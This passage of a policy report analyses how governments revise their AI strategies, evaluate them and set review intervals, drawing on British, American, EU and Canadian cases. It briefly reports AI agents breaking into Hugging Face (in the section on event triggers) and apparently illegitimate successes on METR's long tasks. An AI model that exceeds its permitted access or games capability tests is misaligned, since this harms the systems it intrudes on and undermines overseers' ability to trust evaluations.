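Funding followed less smoothly. The 2021 assessment led to an expert review in 2023, which recommended a very powerful "exascale" computer and a separate research facility for AI. The Sunak government announced both. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion for the two projects, including £800 million for the exascale machine in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. Five months later Labour accepted Clifford's twentyfold target, and in June 2025 it announced £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

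Labour's complaint was fair if the projects had no budget, but it could have paused them for the months it took to write a new strategy. The need for computing power hadn't fallen, and researchers waited about ten months for a decision close to the original one. This is the clearest example of churn in the British case, and it happened in the budget. Someone who read only the two strategies would see steady progress towards more computing power.

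After the change of government, ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. It kept its staff and continued to test models. In July 2025 the government added a compute roadmap, which set out in more detail how to meet the twentyfold target. Since Burnham's reorganisation, the plan no longer has the ministry that commissioned it, but it remains government policy for now.

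### America's quiet plan and its contested ones

The United States has had two kinds of AI strategy, which have changed in very different ways. The more stable one is the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which guides federal research spending. The Obama administration published it in October 2016 with seven priorities, such as long-term research, safety and shared data. In 2019 the first Trump administration kept all seven and added partnerships with companies. In 2023 the Biden administration kept those eight and added international cooperation.

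Three administrations from two parties agreed on every priority they inherited, partly because few voters care how agencies coordinate research and the priorities were broad enough to suit almost anyone. The plan's responsiveness was also limited, because the administrations added new priorities, which is easy, without dropping old ones to make room.

The plans that affect companies changed much more sharply. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, in direct response to generative AI. It required companies to tell the government about their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level no model was publicly known to have reached. By 2025 agencies had carried out many of the tasks in the order.

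Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so the revocation was not a response to any later change in the technology. Nobody had yet had time to learn whether the reports the order required were useful. By the two-part test this is churn, although voters had chosen a candidate who promised it. They may value the result even if it left companies facing different rules within fifteen months.

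*America's AI Action Plan*, which followed in July 2025, had more than 90 proposed actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Trump's officials removed several of Biden's social aims. They asked the federal standards agency, for example, to take references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guidance on AI risk. But they kept more of the earlier work than the revocation suggested:

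- Federal experts would still test advanced models for risks to national security.
- The shared research computing service that began under Biden would continue.
- Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, which extended an existing Biden policy.

Some additions responded to new developments. Support for open models, which anyone can download, came six months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one. Faster permits for data centres were a response to rapidly growing demand for electricity, and Biden had already signed an order on building data centres on federal land.

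A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy the chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and rivals such as China remained shut out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the department announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

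These objections were reasonable, and withdrawing the rule before it applied did less harm than withdrawing it a year later would have. But the facts about chips had hardly changed in four months. Companies planning data centres in a capped country had to prepare for limits that never took effect, and the government learned nothing about whether caps would work.

In September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in December 2026. The White House also told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026).

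The commitments resemble those that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, which also included testing by outsiders. American policy has thus gone from voluntary promises to compulsory reporting, then to neither, and back to voluntary promises. By Howlett and Cashore's test, that sequence looks like churn rather than a response to changing conditions. However, AI became far more capable in the 20 months between the revocation and the accord, and a government that had underestimated the risks would be right to turn back, so the return to voluntary promises may well be responsive.

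### Responsive revisions and churn

| Revision | New fact that explains it | What disappeared | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 to 2026 | Rapid spread of AI agents, AI that can carry out cyberattacks | The promise to double safety staff | Mostly responsive |
| Singapore, 2019 to 2023 | Generative AI | Dated milestones | Responsive, but harder to evaluate |
| Britain, 2021 to 2025 | Models' growing need for computing power | The ten-year plan; two computing projects, one of them soon revived | Responsive text, churn in the budget |
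| US research plans, 2016 to 2023 | Few specific ones | Nothing of substance | Stable |
| US executive order, revoked 2025 | None | Compulsory reports on safety tests | Churn |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | Strong open models, demand for electricity | Social aims | Mixed |
| US chip rule, 2025 | None | The whole rule | Churn |
| US accord, 2026 | Far more capable models | Little | Probably responsive |

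These judgements depend partly on whether one looks at a strategy as a whole or at its separate parts. Britain would look more responsive on the text alone, and worse on the computing budget alone. Another reader could reasonably call the American Action Plan churn because of the aims it removed. Abandoning the executive order and the chip rule is harder to defend as a response to the technology, since the government dropped both before it had any results to judge.

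The speed of a rewrite doesn't explain how much of a strategy changes. Japan rewrote its plan in under seven months but kept its aim, headings and institutions, while Britain took more than three years and dropped a ten-year plan. The two clearest cases of churn came within four months of a new party taking power in Washington, and Britain shelved its computing projects within two months of an election. But the American research plan stayed intact through two changes of party.

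Japan's yearly clause has not yet been tested by a change of government, since Takaichi was prime minister for both plans. A new government could drop the clause as easily as she renewed it, because it exists only in the plan that each Cabinet adopts.

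## What evaluations show about the delivery of AI strategies

A government can revise its AI strategy well and still fail to carry it out. If revision improves results, countries that have updated their strategies should have delivered more of what they promised than countries that haven't. Official evaluations can't settle whether they have, because most record what a government did after publishing a strategy without a comparison.

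### What 27 governments told the OECD

The broadest review covers the European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, under which the European Commission and the member states try to align their AI policies. The EU launched the plan in 2018 and revised it in 2021. One of its main targets is at least 20 billion euros a year in public and private AI investment by 2030.

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on a 2024 survey of all 27 member states and interviews with officials from 23 of them. Each government checked the notes on its own country. The information therefore comes mostly from the people who run the strategies, and some gave far more detail than others. The report describes the position in December 2024, and Luxembourg and Hungary had new strategies by the time it was published eleven months later.

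At the cut-off date, 24 of the 27 countries had an AI strategy and the other three were writing one. Only 12 had a dedicated budget for it. The rest paid for AI through individual ministries or wider digital programmes. The figure of 12 is doubtful, since the OECD gives annual sums for 12 countries but describes one of them, Italy, as having no dedicated budget. Most of the sums are commitments, so governments may not have spent them.

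The OECD's country list allows a rough comparison, since 10 of its 24 countries had updated their strategies by the end of 2024 and 14 had not. The Netherlands is among the 14, although it has since moved its AI policy into a series of digital strategies.

| | Updated (10 countries) | Not updated (14 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an annual sum for AI | 7 | 5 |
| Largest annual sum | France, about €1 billion (€250 million from the AI strategy, the rest from other sources) | Slovenia, €22.5 million |
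| Had indicators for the AI strategy itself | 6 | 3 |

The countries that revised their strategies were more likely to have attached money and indicators to them. But the EU's four largest economies are all in the first column, which explains most of the difference in money. Funding could also lead to revision, because a government whose budget is about to expire has a reason to write a new version, as happened in France.

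Germany and Spain also reported their spending. With a year left, Germany had spent €3.38 billion of its €5 billion (68 per cent) and Spain €390 million of its €500 million (78 per cent). Spain updated its strategy in 2024 and Germany last did so in 2020, but their budgets are too different for this comparison to show much about revision. Austria has no dedicated budget, yet it had completed 55 of the 65 measures it was tracking.

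More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their strategies, but few published the results. France's Court of Auditors assessed the research part of the French strategy in 2023, and three German ministries reviewed theirs in 2023 and 2024. The OECD recommends common indicators for the whole EU so that progress can be compared.

### A revised plan with the old targets

The 2021 update to the Coordinated Plan left one of its main weaknesses in place. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) still described the plan's investment targets as "too vague and not updated". The auditors also found that the Commission's coordination with member states had limited effects and that nobody monitored investment systematically.

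Some of the failures did not come from the text of the plan, so revising it more often would not have fixed them. The EU spent 600 million euros less on AI than intended because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, had a delayed start in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

The auditors asked the Commission to reassess the investment targets by 2025, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *The European Union must set national AI investment targets*. The Commission welcomed the audit, and in November 2024 the member states' ministers agreed that AI projects needed measurable targets. The Council of the EU added that new indicators should not create extra work for governments or funded organisations.

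Most of the response since then has been about measurement. An OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes a way to estimate AI investment in each member state from national accounts. It divides the total into skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. The European Commission (2026) plans to use the method in a new AI Observatory and is using the OECD's review as a baseline for updating national plans.

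The Commission launched another plan, the AI Continent Action Plan, in 2025. A year later it reported 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and 76 expressions of interest in building larger ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. These figures show activity, but not whether European companies are using AI more or investing more in it.

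### Canada beat targets it had already met

Canada has evaluated both phases of its first AI strategy. A 2022 evaluation found that the first phase had attracted and kept researchers and improved coordination between the three national AI institutes. The second phase provided 443.8 million Canadian dollars for 2021 to 2031. *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), covers this phase up to March 2025.

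The evaluators used programme data, five surveys, four case studies and 38 interviews. The interviewees were ministry managers, leaders of funded organisations, holders of funded research chairs or members of advisory committees, so most had an interest in the strategy's success. Survey response rates ranged from 20 to 60 per cent.

The strategy beat most of its targets, but some were very easy. The institutes aimed to have 250 active partnerships by March 2026 and already had 314 in 2021–22, the first year of the second phase. They also had 175 research teams that year, against a target of 150. The number of teams did grow to 360 by 2023–24, but meeting targets that had already been exceeded in the first year doesn't show that the strategy worked.

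The harder parts of the strategy went less well. A project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late, mainly because of procurement and the number of organisations involved. It spent nothing in 2022–23, the year ChatGPT was released and demand for computing power began to rise sharply. Revising the strategy at a better time would have done little to help a project delayed by procurement.

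Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers also fell, from 10 per cent in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3 per cent in 2022, when it ranked sixth. The number of researchers in Canada grew over the same period.

ISED acknowledged that it could not easily separate the strategy's effect from that of other federal AI programmes. The closest it came was asking recipients what they would have done without the money. Among researchers with chairs, 42 per cent said their work would not have happened. Among companies leading commercial projects, 38 per cent said they would not have gone ahead, and the rest said they would have done less or started an average of 1.7 years later. These figures are probably upper limits, because recipients have an incentive to say the money was essential.

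### How much the evaluation shaped the 2026 strategy

Several parts of the 2026 strategy match the evaluation's findings. The evaluators praised the stable five-year funding of the research chairs, and the government now plans to increase the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200. The evaluators also found weak commercial use of Canadian research, and the government promised the institutes 130 million dollars for commercialisation. They recommended better coordination between programmes and more support for international partnerships, and ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* includes both in some form.

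That doesn't prove the evaluation caused these changes. In the strategy's foreword, the minister credits more than 11,000 consultation responses and a 28-member task force. Many of those consulted made points similar to the evaluation's. For example, the Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* argued that Canada's lead in research had not become broad innovation or productivity gains. The government would probably have turned towards business use of AI even without the evaluation.

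The two documents have few measures in common. The main outcomes in the 2026 strategy include 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031, a 3 per cent rise in GDP, and an increase in the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. None of these continues the earlier counts of partnerships, research teams or graduates. Readers can, however, track the number of chairs from 113 in 2021–22 to the new goal.

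The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026) called the adoption target "made for the headlines" and objected to the assumption that productivity and jobs will follow once enough firms use AI. The target's starting point is also unclear. ISED's evaluation put adoption at 4.7 per cent of firms in 2024, while the strategy gives 12 per cent for the year to mid-2025. Adoption may have more than doubled in about a year, or the two figures may come from different questions put to different firms.

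Critics also found the new strategy hard to hold to a timetable. Deschamps (2026) reported in *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* that the strategy doesn't explain how all its initiatives will work or how soon they will come. A future evaluator could judge whether the final targets were met but would have trouble telling whether a given programme was late.

### Britain's score of 38 out of 50

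A year after accepting Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations, the British government announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of them. This figure is the government's own assessment. It comes from *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, a progress report by DSIT, the science and technology department that Burnham later abolished. The prime minister's data science team produced the accompanying dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

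The score also gives every action the same weight, so publishing guidance counts as much as building a supercomputer. If a government finishes the easy actions first, its score will rise quickly and then stall. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that only half of the recommendations on regulation had been met. Officials were still working with regulators on a scheme that would let companies test AI products under supervision. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li called the anniversary "a predictable flurry of reassurance" and asked whether Britain was any closer to tangible economic gains.

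Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an infographic published alongside the report. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The plan called for a twentyfold increase by 2030, but the 2030 target is 420 exaFLOPs, which is twenty times the 2025 figure, so the tenfold rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't count towards that increase. Britain has 5 per cent of the capacity it needs, and capacity would have to grow by more than 80 per cent every year to reach the target.

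According to the same report, 68 billion pounds of private and other investment has been pledged since January 2025. Companies can cancel or delay pledges, and some would have invested in Britain without the plan. The score also doesn't show whether the 2025 plan did better than the 2021 strategy it replaced. That comparison would require scoring the 2021 actions in the same way.

### Why nobody can read the effect of revision from these data

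A proper test would compare changes in patents, publications, investment or business use of AI after a country revised its strategy with changes in similar countries that did not. None of the evaluations above does this or isolates the effect of revision in any other way.

The effects of adopting or updating an AI strategy would be hard to measure from the European data. Of the ten EU countries that had updated their strategies by the end of 2024, seven published their latest update that year. Those updates have had little time to produce results, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of generative AI, which was spreading everywhere at the same time. Only three countries had no strategy, too few to serve as a baseline for the effect of adopting one.

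The groups are also small. Suppose the share of firms using AI varies between countries with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to strategy. With ten countries in one group and 14 in the other, revision would have to raise adoption by about 4 points before a researcher could tell its effect from chance. In a country where 12 per cent of firms use AI, that would be an increase of a third, which is a large effect to expect from a new document.

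Comparing pairs of similar countries might be more useful. Denmark published its first strategy in 2019 and a new approach in 2024, while neighbouring Sweden kept its 2018 strategy and was still writing a successor in 2025. If AI use by Danish and Swedish firms diverges in the next few years, the difference in strategy would be one possible explanation, but one pair would not be conclusive.

### Why rankings don't help

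International AI rankings give every country a score, but these scores are hard to use as a test of whether frequent revision works, because rich countries tend both to revise their strategies more and to score higher.

If richer countries score higher on an AI index and revise their AI strategies more often, the countries that revise can average higher scores even when revision does harm. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, the ten rich ones score 60 points and the ten poor ones score 30. Eight of the rich countries and two of the poor ones have revised their strategies. If revision has no effect, the countries that revised average 54 points and the others 36. If revision lowers a country's score by 5 points, the countries that revised still average 13 points more than the others.

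Comparing countries of similar wealth removes part of this problem, but the answer then depends on which two countries are compared. Germany has updated its strategy once and France twice, yet 26 per cent of small and medium-sized German firms use AI, against 18 per cent of French ones, according to figures in Canada's 2026 strategy. This difference does not show that revising a strategy discourages firms from using AI.

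Canada's government aimed to rank at least fourth in the G7 on the Tortoise Global AI Index and second on Stanford University's index. Canada came third on both, so it met the first target and missed the second. The Tortoise index partly measures a government's commitment to AI, so publishing or updating a strategy might improve a country's rank even if nothing else changed.

### Which indicators have to stay the same

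Governments can change their targets and still compare versions of a strategy, as long as they keep measuring the same things in the same way. Researchers could still follow progress if Canada raised its adoption goal from 60 to 80 per cent, but not if it changed the survey behind the 12 per cent figure.

The cases above suggest five measures that should survive every revision.

| Indicator | What has to stay fixed | Problem it would avoid |
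|---|---|---|
| Public money spent on AI | What counts as AI, and spending instead of commitments | Most EU countries can't separate AI from other digital spending |
| Computing power | The unit and the baseline year | Britain's increase looks like half of its target or a twentieth |
| Business use of AI | The survey question and the types of firm | Canada has two very different starting points |
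| Researchers | The definition, and the country's share of the world total | Canada's numbers grew while its share of elite researchers fell |
| Earlier commitments | A public list marking each as met, dropped or moved | Replaced targets disappear before anyone can judge them |

The first four show whether conditions in the country are changing, and the fifth shows whether the government is doing what it said. Either kind can mislead on its own, because a government can complete every action on its list while firms ignore AI, and adoption can rise sharply thanks to a product released abroad while the strategy goes unused.

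Some definitions will have to change as the technology does. As AI becomes part of ordinary office software, a survey question written in 2021 may miss most of its use. Statisticians can ask the old and new questions side by side for a year to make the results comparable. If 12 per cent of firms answer yes to the old question and 15 per cent to the new one, a later result of 20 per cent on the new question corresponds to about 16 per cent on the old. Without the year of overlap, use would appear to have risen from 12 to 20 per cent, about twice the increase measured by the old question.

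A national statistics office is also a safer choice than a ministry for collecting the figures, because a ministry can lose interest in a measure or disappear, as Britain's science and technology department did six months after publishing its score. Canada's adoption target runs until 2034, and if the country keeps replacing its strategy every four or five years, at least one new version will appear before then. The new version can change the target, but the survey should stay the same.

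## How fast AI moves, and the review intervals governments have set for it

How often a government needs to revise its AI strategy depends partly on how quickly AI changes. The simple formula for the review interval represents this as v, the speed at which a strategy goes out of date. Nobody has measured v, but researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve, which gives a rough idea of how much a review has to catch up with after one, two or five years.

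### Three measures of the pace

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's "time horizon", but this report uses "task length" to avoid confusion with the horizon of a strategy.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a task length of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added the following February, at about 12 hours. METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, so some of the fivefold rise may come from the new tasks.

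The long-term trend is more reliable than a comparison of any two models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023.

Models improve more slowly when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested this on 43 benchmarks. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

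The third measure is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines that Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced in January 2025, when the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent. The newer model could use tools and the earlier ones could not, so the 66-point rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

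The table extends each trend at a constant pace. The exam score has risen by about 36 points a year, so it would reach 100 per cent in about nine months.

| Measure | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, at the pace since 2019 | 3.6 times | 13 times | About 600 times |
| Task length, at the pace since 2023 | 6.9 times | 48 times | About 16,000 times |
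| Task length without written reasoning | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | At the top of the scale | No room left to rise | No room left to rise |

The five-year column is arithmetic and shouldn't be read as a forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the latest growth even higher, at about tenfold a year, but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The column does show how quickly the uncertainty grows. The two METR trends differ by a factor of two after one year and 25 after five. Starting from 12 hours, the slower trend leads after five years to tasks that would take a person almost four working years, and the faster one to tasks that would take 95, which is too wide a range for one sensible five-year rule.

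Forecasters have trouble predicting AI progress even a few months ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of how long the software tasks AI can complete would be by the end of 2026, measured by the time they take people. The median was 24 hours and the lower estimate was 15. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

Still, a strategy, such as a country's plan for training teachers, does not go out of date in proportion to the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and AI agents do worse on the messier work that fills most jobs. These figures are therefore better evidence about the parts of a strategy that depend directly on what AI can do, such as safety tests and limits on risky models.

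The tests also go out of date. METR introduced its measure in March 2025 and warned 14 months later that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, and METR's list still lacked the newest models in October 2026.

### The review clauses now in force

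AI laws generally have firmer review clauses than AI strategies. The table lists the main review clauses outside Japan. It also includes the International AI Safety Report, which has no legal force but is the most regular review of the evidence.

| What is under review | Reviewer | Interval | First due | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: lists of banned and high-risk uses | European Commission | 1 year | August 2025 | Published May 2026 |
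| EU AI Act: high-risk areas, transparency, supervision | European Commission | 4 years | August 2028 | Not yet due |
| EU AI Act: the whole law | European Commission | 4 years | August 2029 | Not yet due |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | EU AI Office | At most 2 years | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: national AI plan | Science ministry | 3 years | 2029 at the earliest | Not yet due |
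| California's SB 53: definitions of the models and firms covered | Department of Technology | 1 year | January 2027 | Not yet due |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | About 1 year, with interim updates | Early 2026 | On time |

The first EU interval comes from the European Commission's *Article 112*, the review clause of the EU AI Act, and the 2029 date comes from the copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission set the two-year limit for the code of practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act.

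Companies have shorter deadlines than governments. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works, according to the law firm Kennedys. California also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. A company could therefore revise its safety framework several times before the EU first evaluates the whole Act.

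South Korea's three-year interval applies to the plan. The law leaves the computing threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which the government can change separately. In California, the legislature decides whether to change the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, including that threshold.

Only two of the seven reviews have fallen due. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Its experts also published updates in October and November 2025, because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Their job was easier than the Commission's in one respect, since they summarise evidence and don't decide whether to change a law.

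### What the EU's first yearly review found

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first yearly review was due about a year later. The Commission sent it to the Council on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected from media reports between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent were worth examining in more detail.

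The evidence was almost a year old on publication. At METR's two rates, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown between 3.5 and 6.5 times in that time. One member state had suggested banning AI systems built to develop malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably covered the risk and marked it for monitoring. That was a reasonable response to the evidence of mid-2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 campaigners were writing to EU leaders about models with dangerous cyberattack abilities.

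Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the lists, since they had almost no experience of using them. The bans had applied for only a few months, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. The Commission agreed that a fuller evaluation would need at least a year of experience with the bans. A yearly review can come too early to show whether a new law works, even if the technology has already changed by then.

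The review found one clear gap in the existing bans, which did not cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council added both to the banned list in a law of 8 July 2026, seven weeks after the report. They had been negotiating the law since 2025, so the review probably supported the change more than it caused it.

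The next yearly review is due in 2026, and the Commission plans to gather data from national authorities continuously instead of starting afresh. That should shorten the delay between collecting evidence and reporting it.

### Moving the high-risk deadline

The same law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring, policing and access to essential services. Developers of these systems will have to meet requirements for risk management and accuracy, among others. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

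| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers mainly cited delays in the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and in the national authorities that would supervise them. Keeping the old dates would have raised costs without making the rules work. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

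Industry groups had asked for the delay. European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, said start-ups had long wanted time to apply the standards before facing penalties. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade body, also called the postponement urgent in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), but wanted lawmakers to pass the delay separately and take longer over deeper reforms. It feared a rushed law would leave the Act's other problems in place for years.

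The EU's joint board of data protection authorities and its own data protection supervisor were concerned about the postponement because AI was changing so quickly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay short. Lawmakers kept the August 2026 date for labelling AI-generated content but gave systems already on the market four more months.

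Civil society groups had opposed a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025, 43 associations wrote to the Commission against postponing or reopening the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The digital rights network EDRi published the letter as *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which criticised industry for its part in the late standards. Consumer groups argued in BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the change would undermine the work of businesses that had already prepared.

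The case for delay was strong by 2026, because companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But the standards were missing because the EU and its standards bodies had failed to produce them, and companies that had prepared on time bore some of the consequences.

Nobody has published an estimate of that cost, but an example with invented numbers shows how it arises. A firm can prepare early for €400,000, but will spend another €150,000 on rework if the deadline moves and the standards change. Waiting costs it €600,000 for a rushed job if the deadline holds, or €400,000 if the deadline moves. With a 20 per cent chance of a delay, preparing early costs €430,000 on average and waiting costs €560,000. With a 70 per cent chance, preparing early costs €505,000 and waiting costs €460,000. Waiting is cheaper on average when the chance of a delay is above 57 per cent. Each postponement gives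 firms a reason to raise their estimate of that chance. Firms that wait as a result are less ready for the next deadline, which makes another delay more likely.

The 16-month delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The rules generally apply to systems launched before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterward. A hiring tool that a company launches in November 2027 and leaves unchanged may therefore never have to comply, unless public authorities use it.

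Reopening the law also led to changes that had little to do with late standards. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Both BEUC and the data protection regulators had argued against weakening that duty.

Whether the new dates hold depends on the supporting material. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidance on how the Act fits with product safety laws. Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the public register of high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027. If either is late, firms will have little time before December.

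The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its code of practice came out in July 2025 instead of May, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the rules still began to apply that August. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes. Fewer outside bodies had to be ready for these rules, because one office enforces them and the code stood in for the missing standards.

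### Proposals for when to review

Governments and campaigners have proposed four main ways to time reviews, and most existing laws combine at least two.

#### Yearly reviews

The EU and California require yearly reviews of parts of their AI laws, and Japan promises a yearly revision of its whole AI plan. A fixed date prevents officials from putting off a review forever. The main objection, which member states raised with the Commission, is that a year is too short to learn whether a rule worked. Yearly reviews also take up staff time and may make companies expect constant change.

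Both problems shrink if a review doesn't have to end in a revision. The Commission left its two lists almost unchanged and recorded several uses to watch. The AI Office goes further in separating review from revision. In November 2026 it gave the Act's advisory forum a stocktaking of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and the AI Board, where member states meet, also received one. Officials could repeat such a briefing several times a year without changing the law.

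#### Event triggers

Under the EU code, companies must reassess their safety frameworks whenever they have reason to doubt them, regardless of the date. A government could likewise review its own rules when a model passes a set level of ability or an AI system causes a serious accident.

Incidents in 2026 show why reviews triggered by events are attractive. Uuk reports that after incidents including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. But it was enforcing existing rules. The AI Act's review clause lists no event that would oblige the Commission to reconsider those rules.

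It is hard to tell when a review trigger based on AI ability has been met. A government that promised a review when a model's task length passed 16 hours would have found in May 2026 that METR could no longer reliably measure task lengths above that point. Companies also hold most of the information. Signatories of the letter to EU leaders, including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims.

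Waiting for an incident avoids the measurement problem, but by then someone may already have been harmed. Under the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Lawmakers dropped the readiness condition and kept only the fixed date. Companies can now plan around that date, but the rules will not start early if the standards are ready sooner.

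#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued in *Forbes* in 2012 that new technology laws should expire after about 18 months. Lawmakers would then have to justify keeping an outdated rule, instead of its critics having to get it repealed.

An 18-month sunset would have ended the AI Act in February 2026, before most of its duties had started. Companies would also have had good reason to wait for it to lapse. America's wind industry went through something similar when its tax credit kept expiring.

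The EU already uses a milder version. The Commission's power to change technical parts of the AI Act lasts for five years from August 2024. Nine months before that period ends, the Commission must report on how it has used the power. The power then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers can therefore stop it at regular intervals, but it does not lapse if they fail to act.

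#### Expert bodies

Legislators can also set a law's goals and let a specialised body adjust the numbers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as potentially very risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The July 2026 amendments, which needed a vote by both, took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was fast for EU legislation.

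Critics worry about who would influence such a body. In *Euronews (2025)*, the technology lobby CCIA complained that the Commission's proposal for these amendments missed a chance to raise the "outdated" computing threshold. Raising it would free some models from the strictest duties. EDRi and its allies thought industry had too much influence on the code of practice. Resources are another weakness. BEUC warned that the AI Office already struggled with its existing tasks, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

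Delegation is safer when elected lawmakers keep a veto, as they do in the EU, and when the law specifies the threshold's purpose. A body that had to explain why a higher figure still covered the dangerous models would find it harder to raise the threshold just because companies asked. Delegation also does not guarantee quick revision. The EU threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, two years after the Act took effect.

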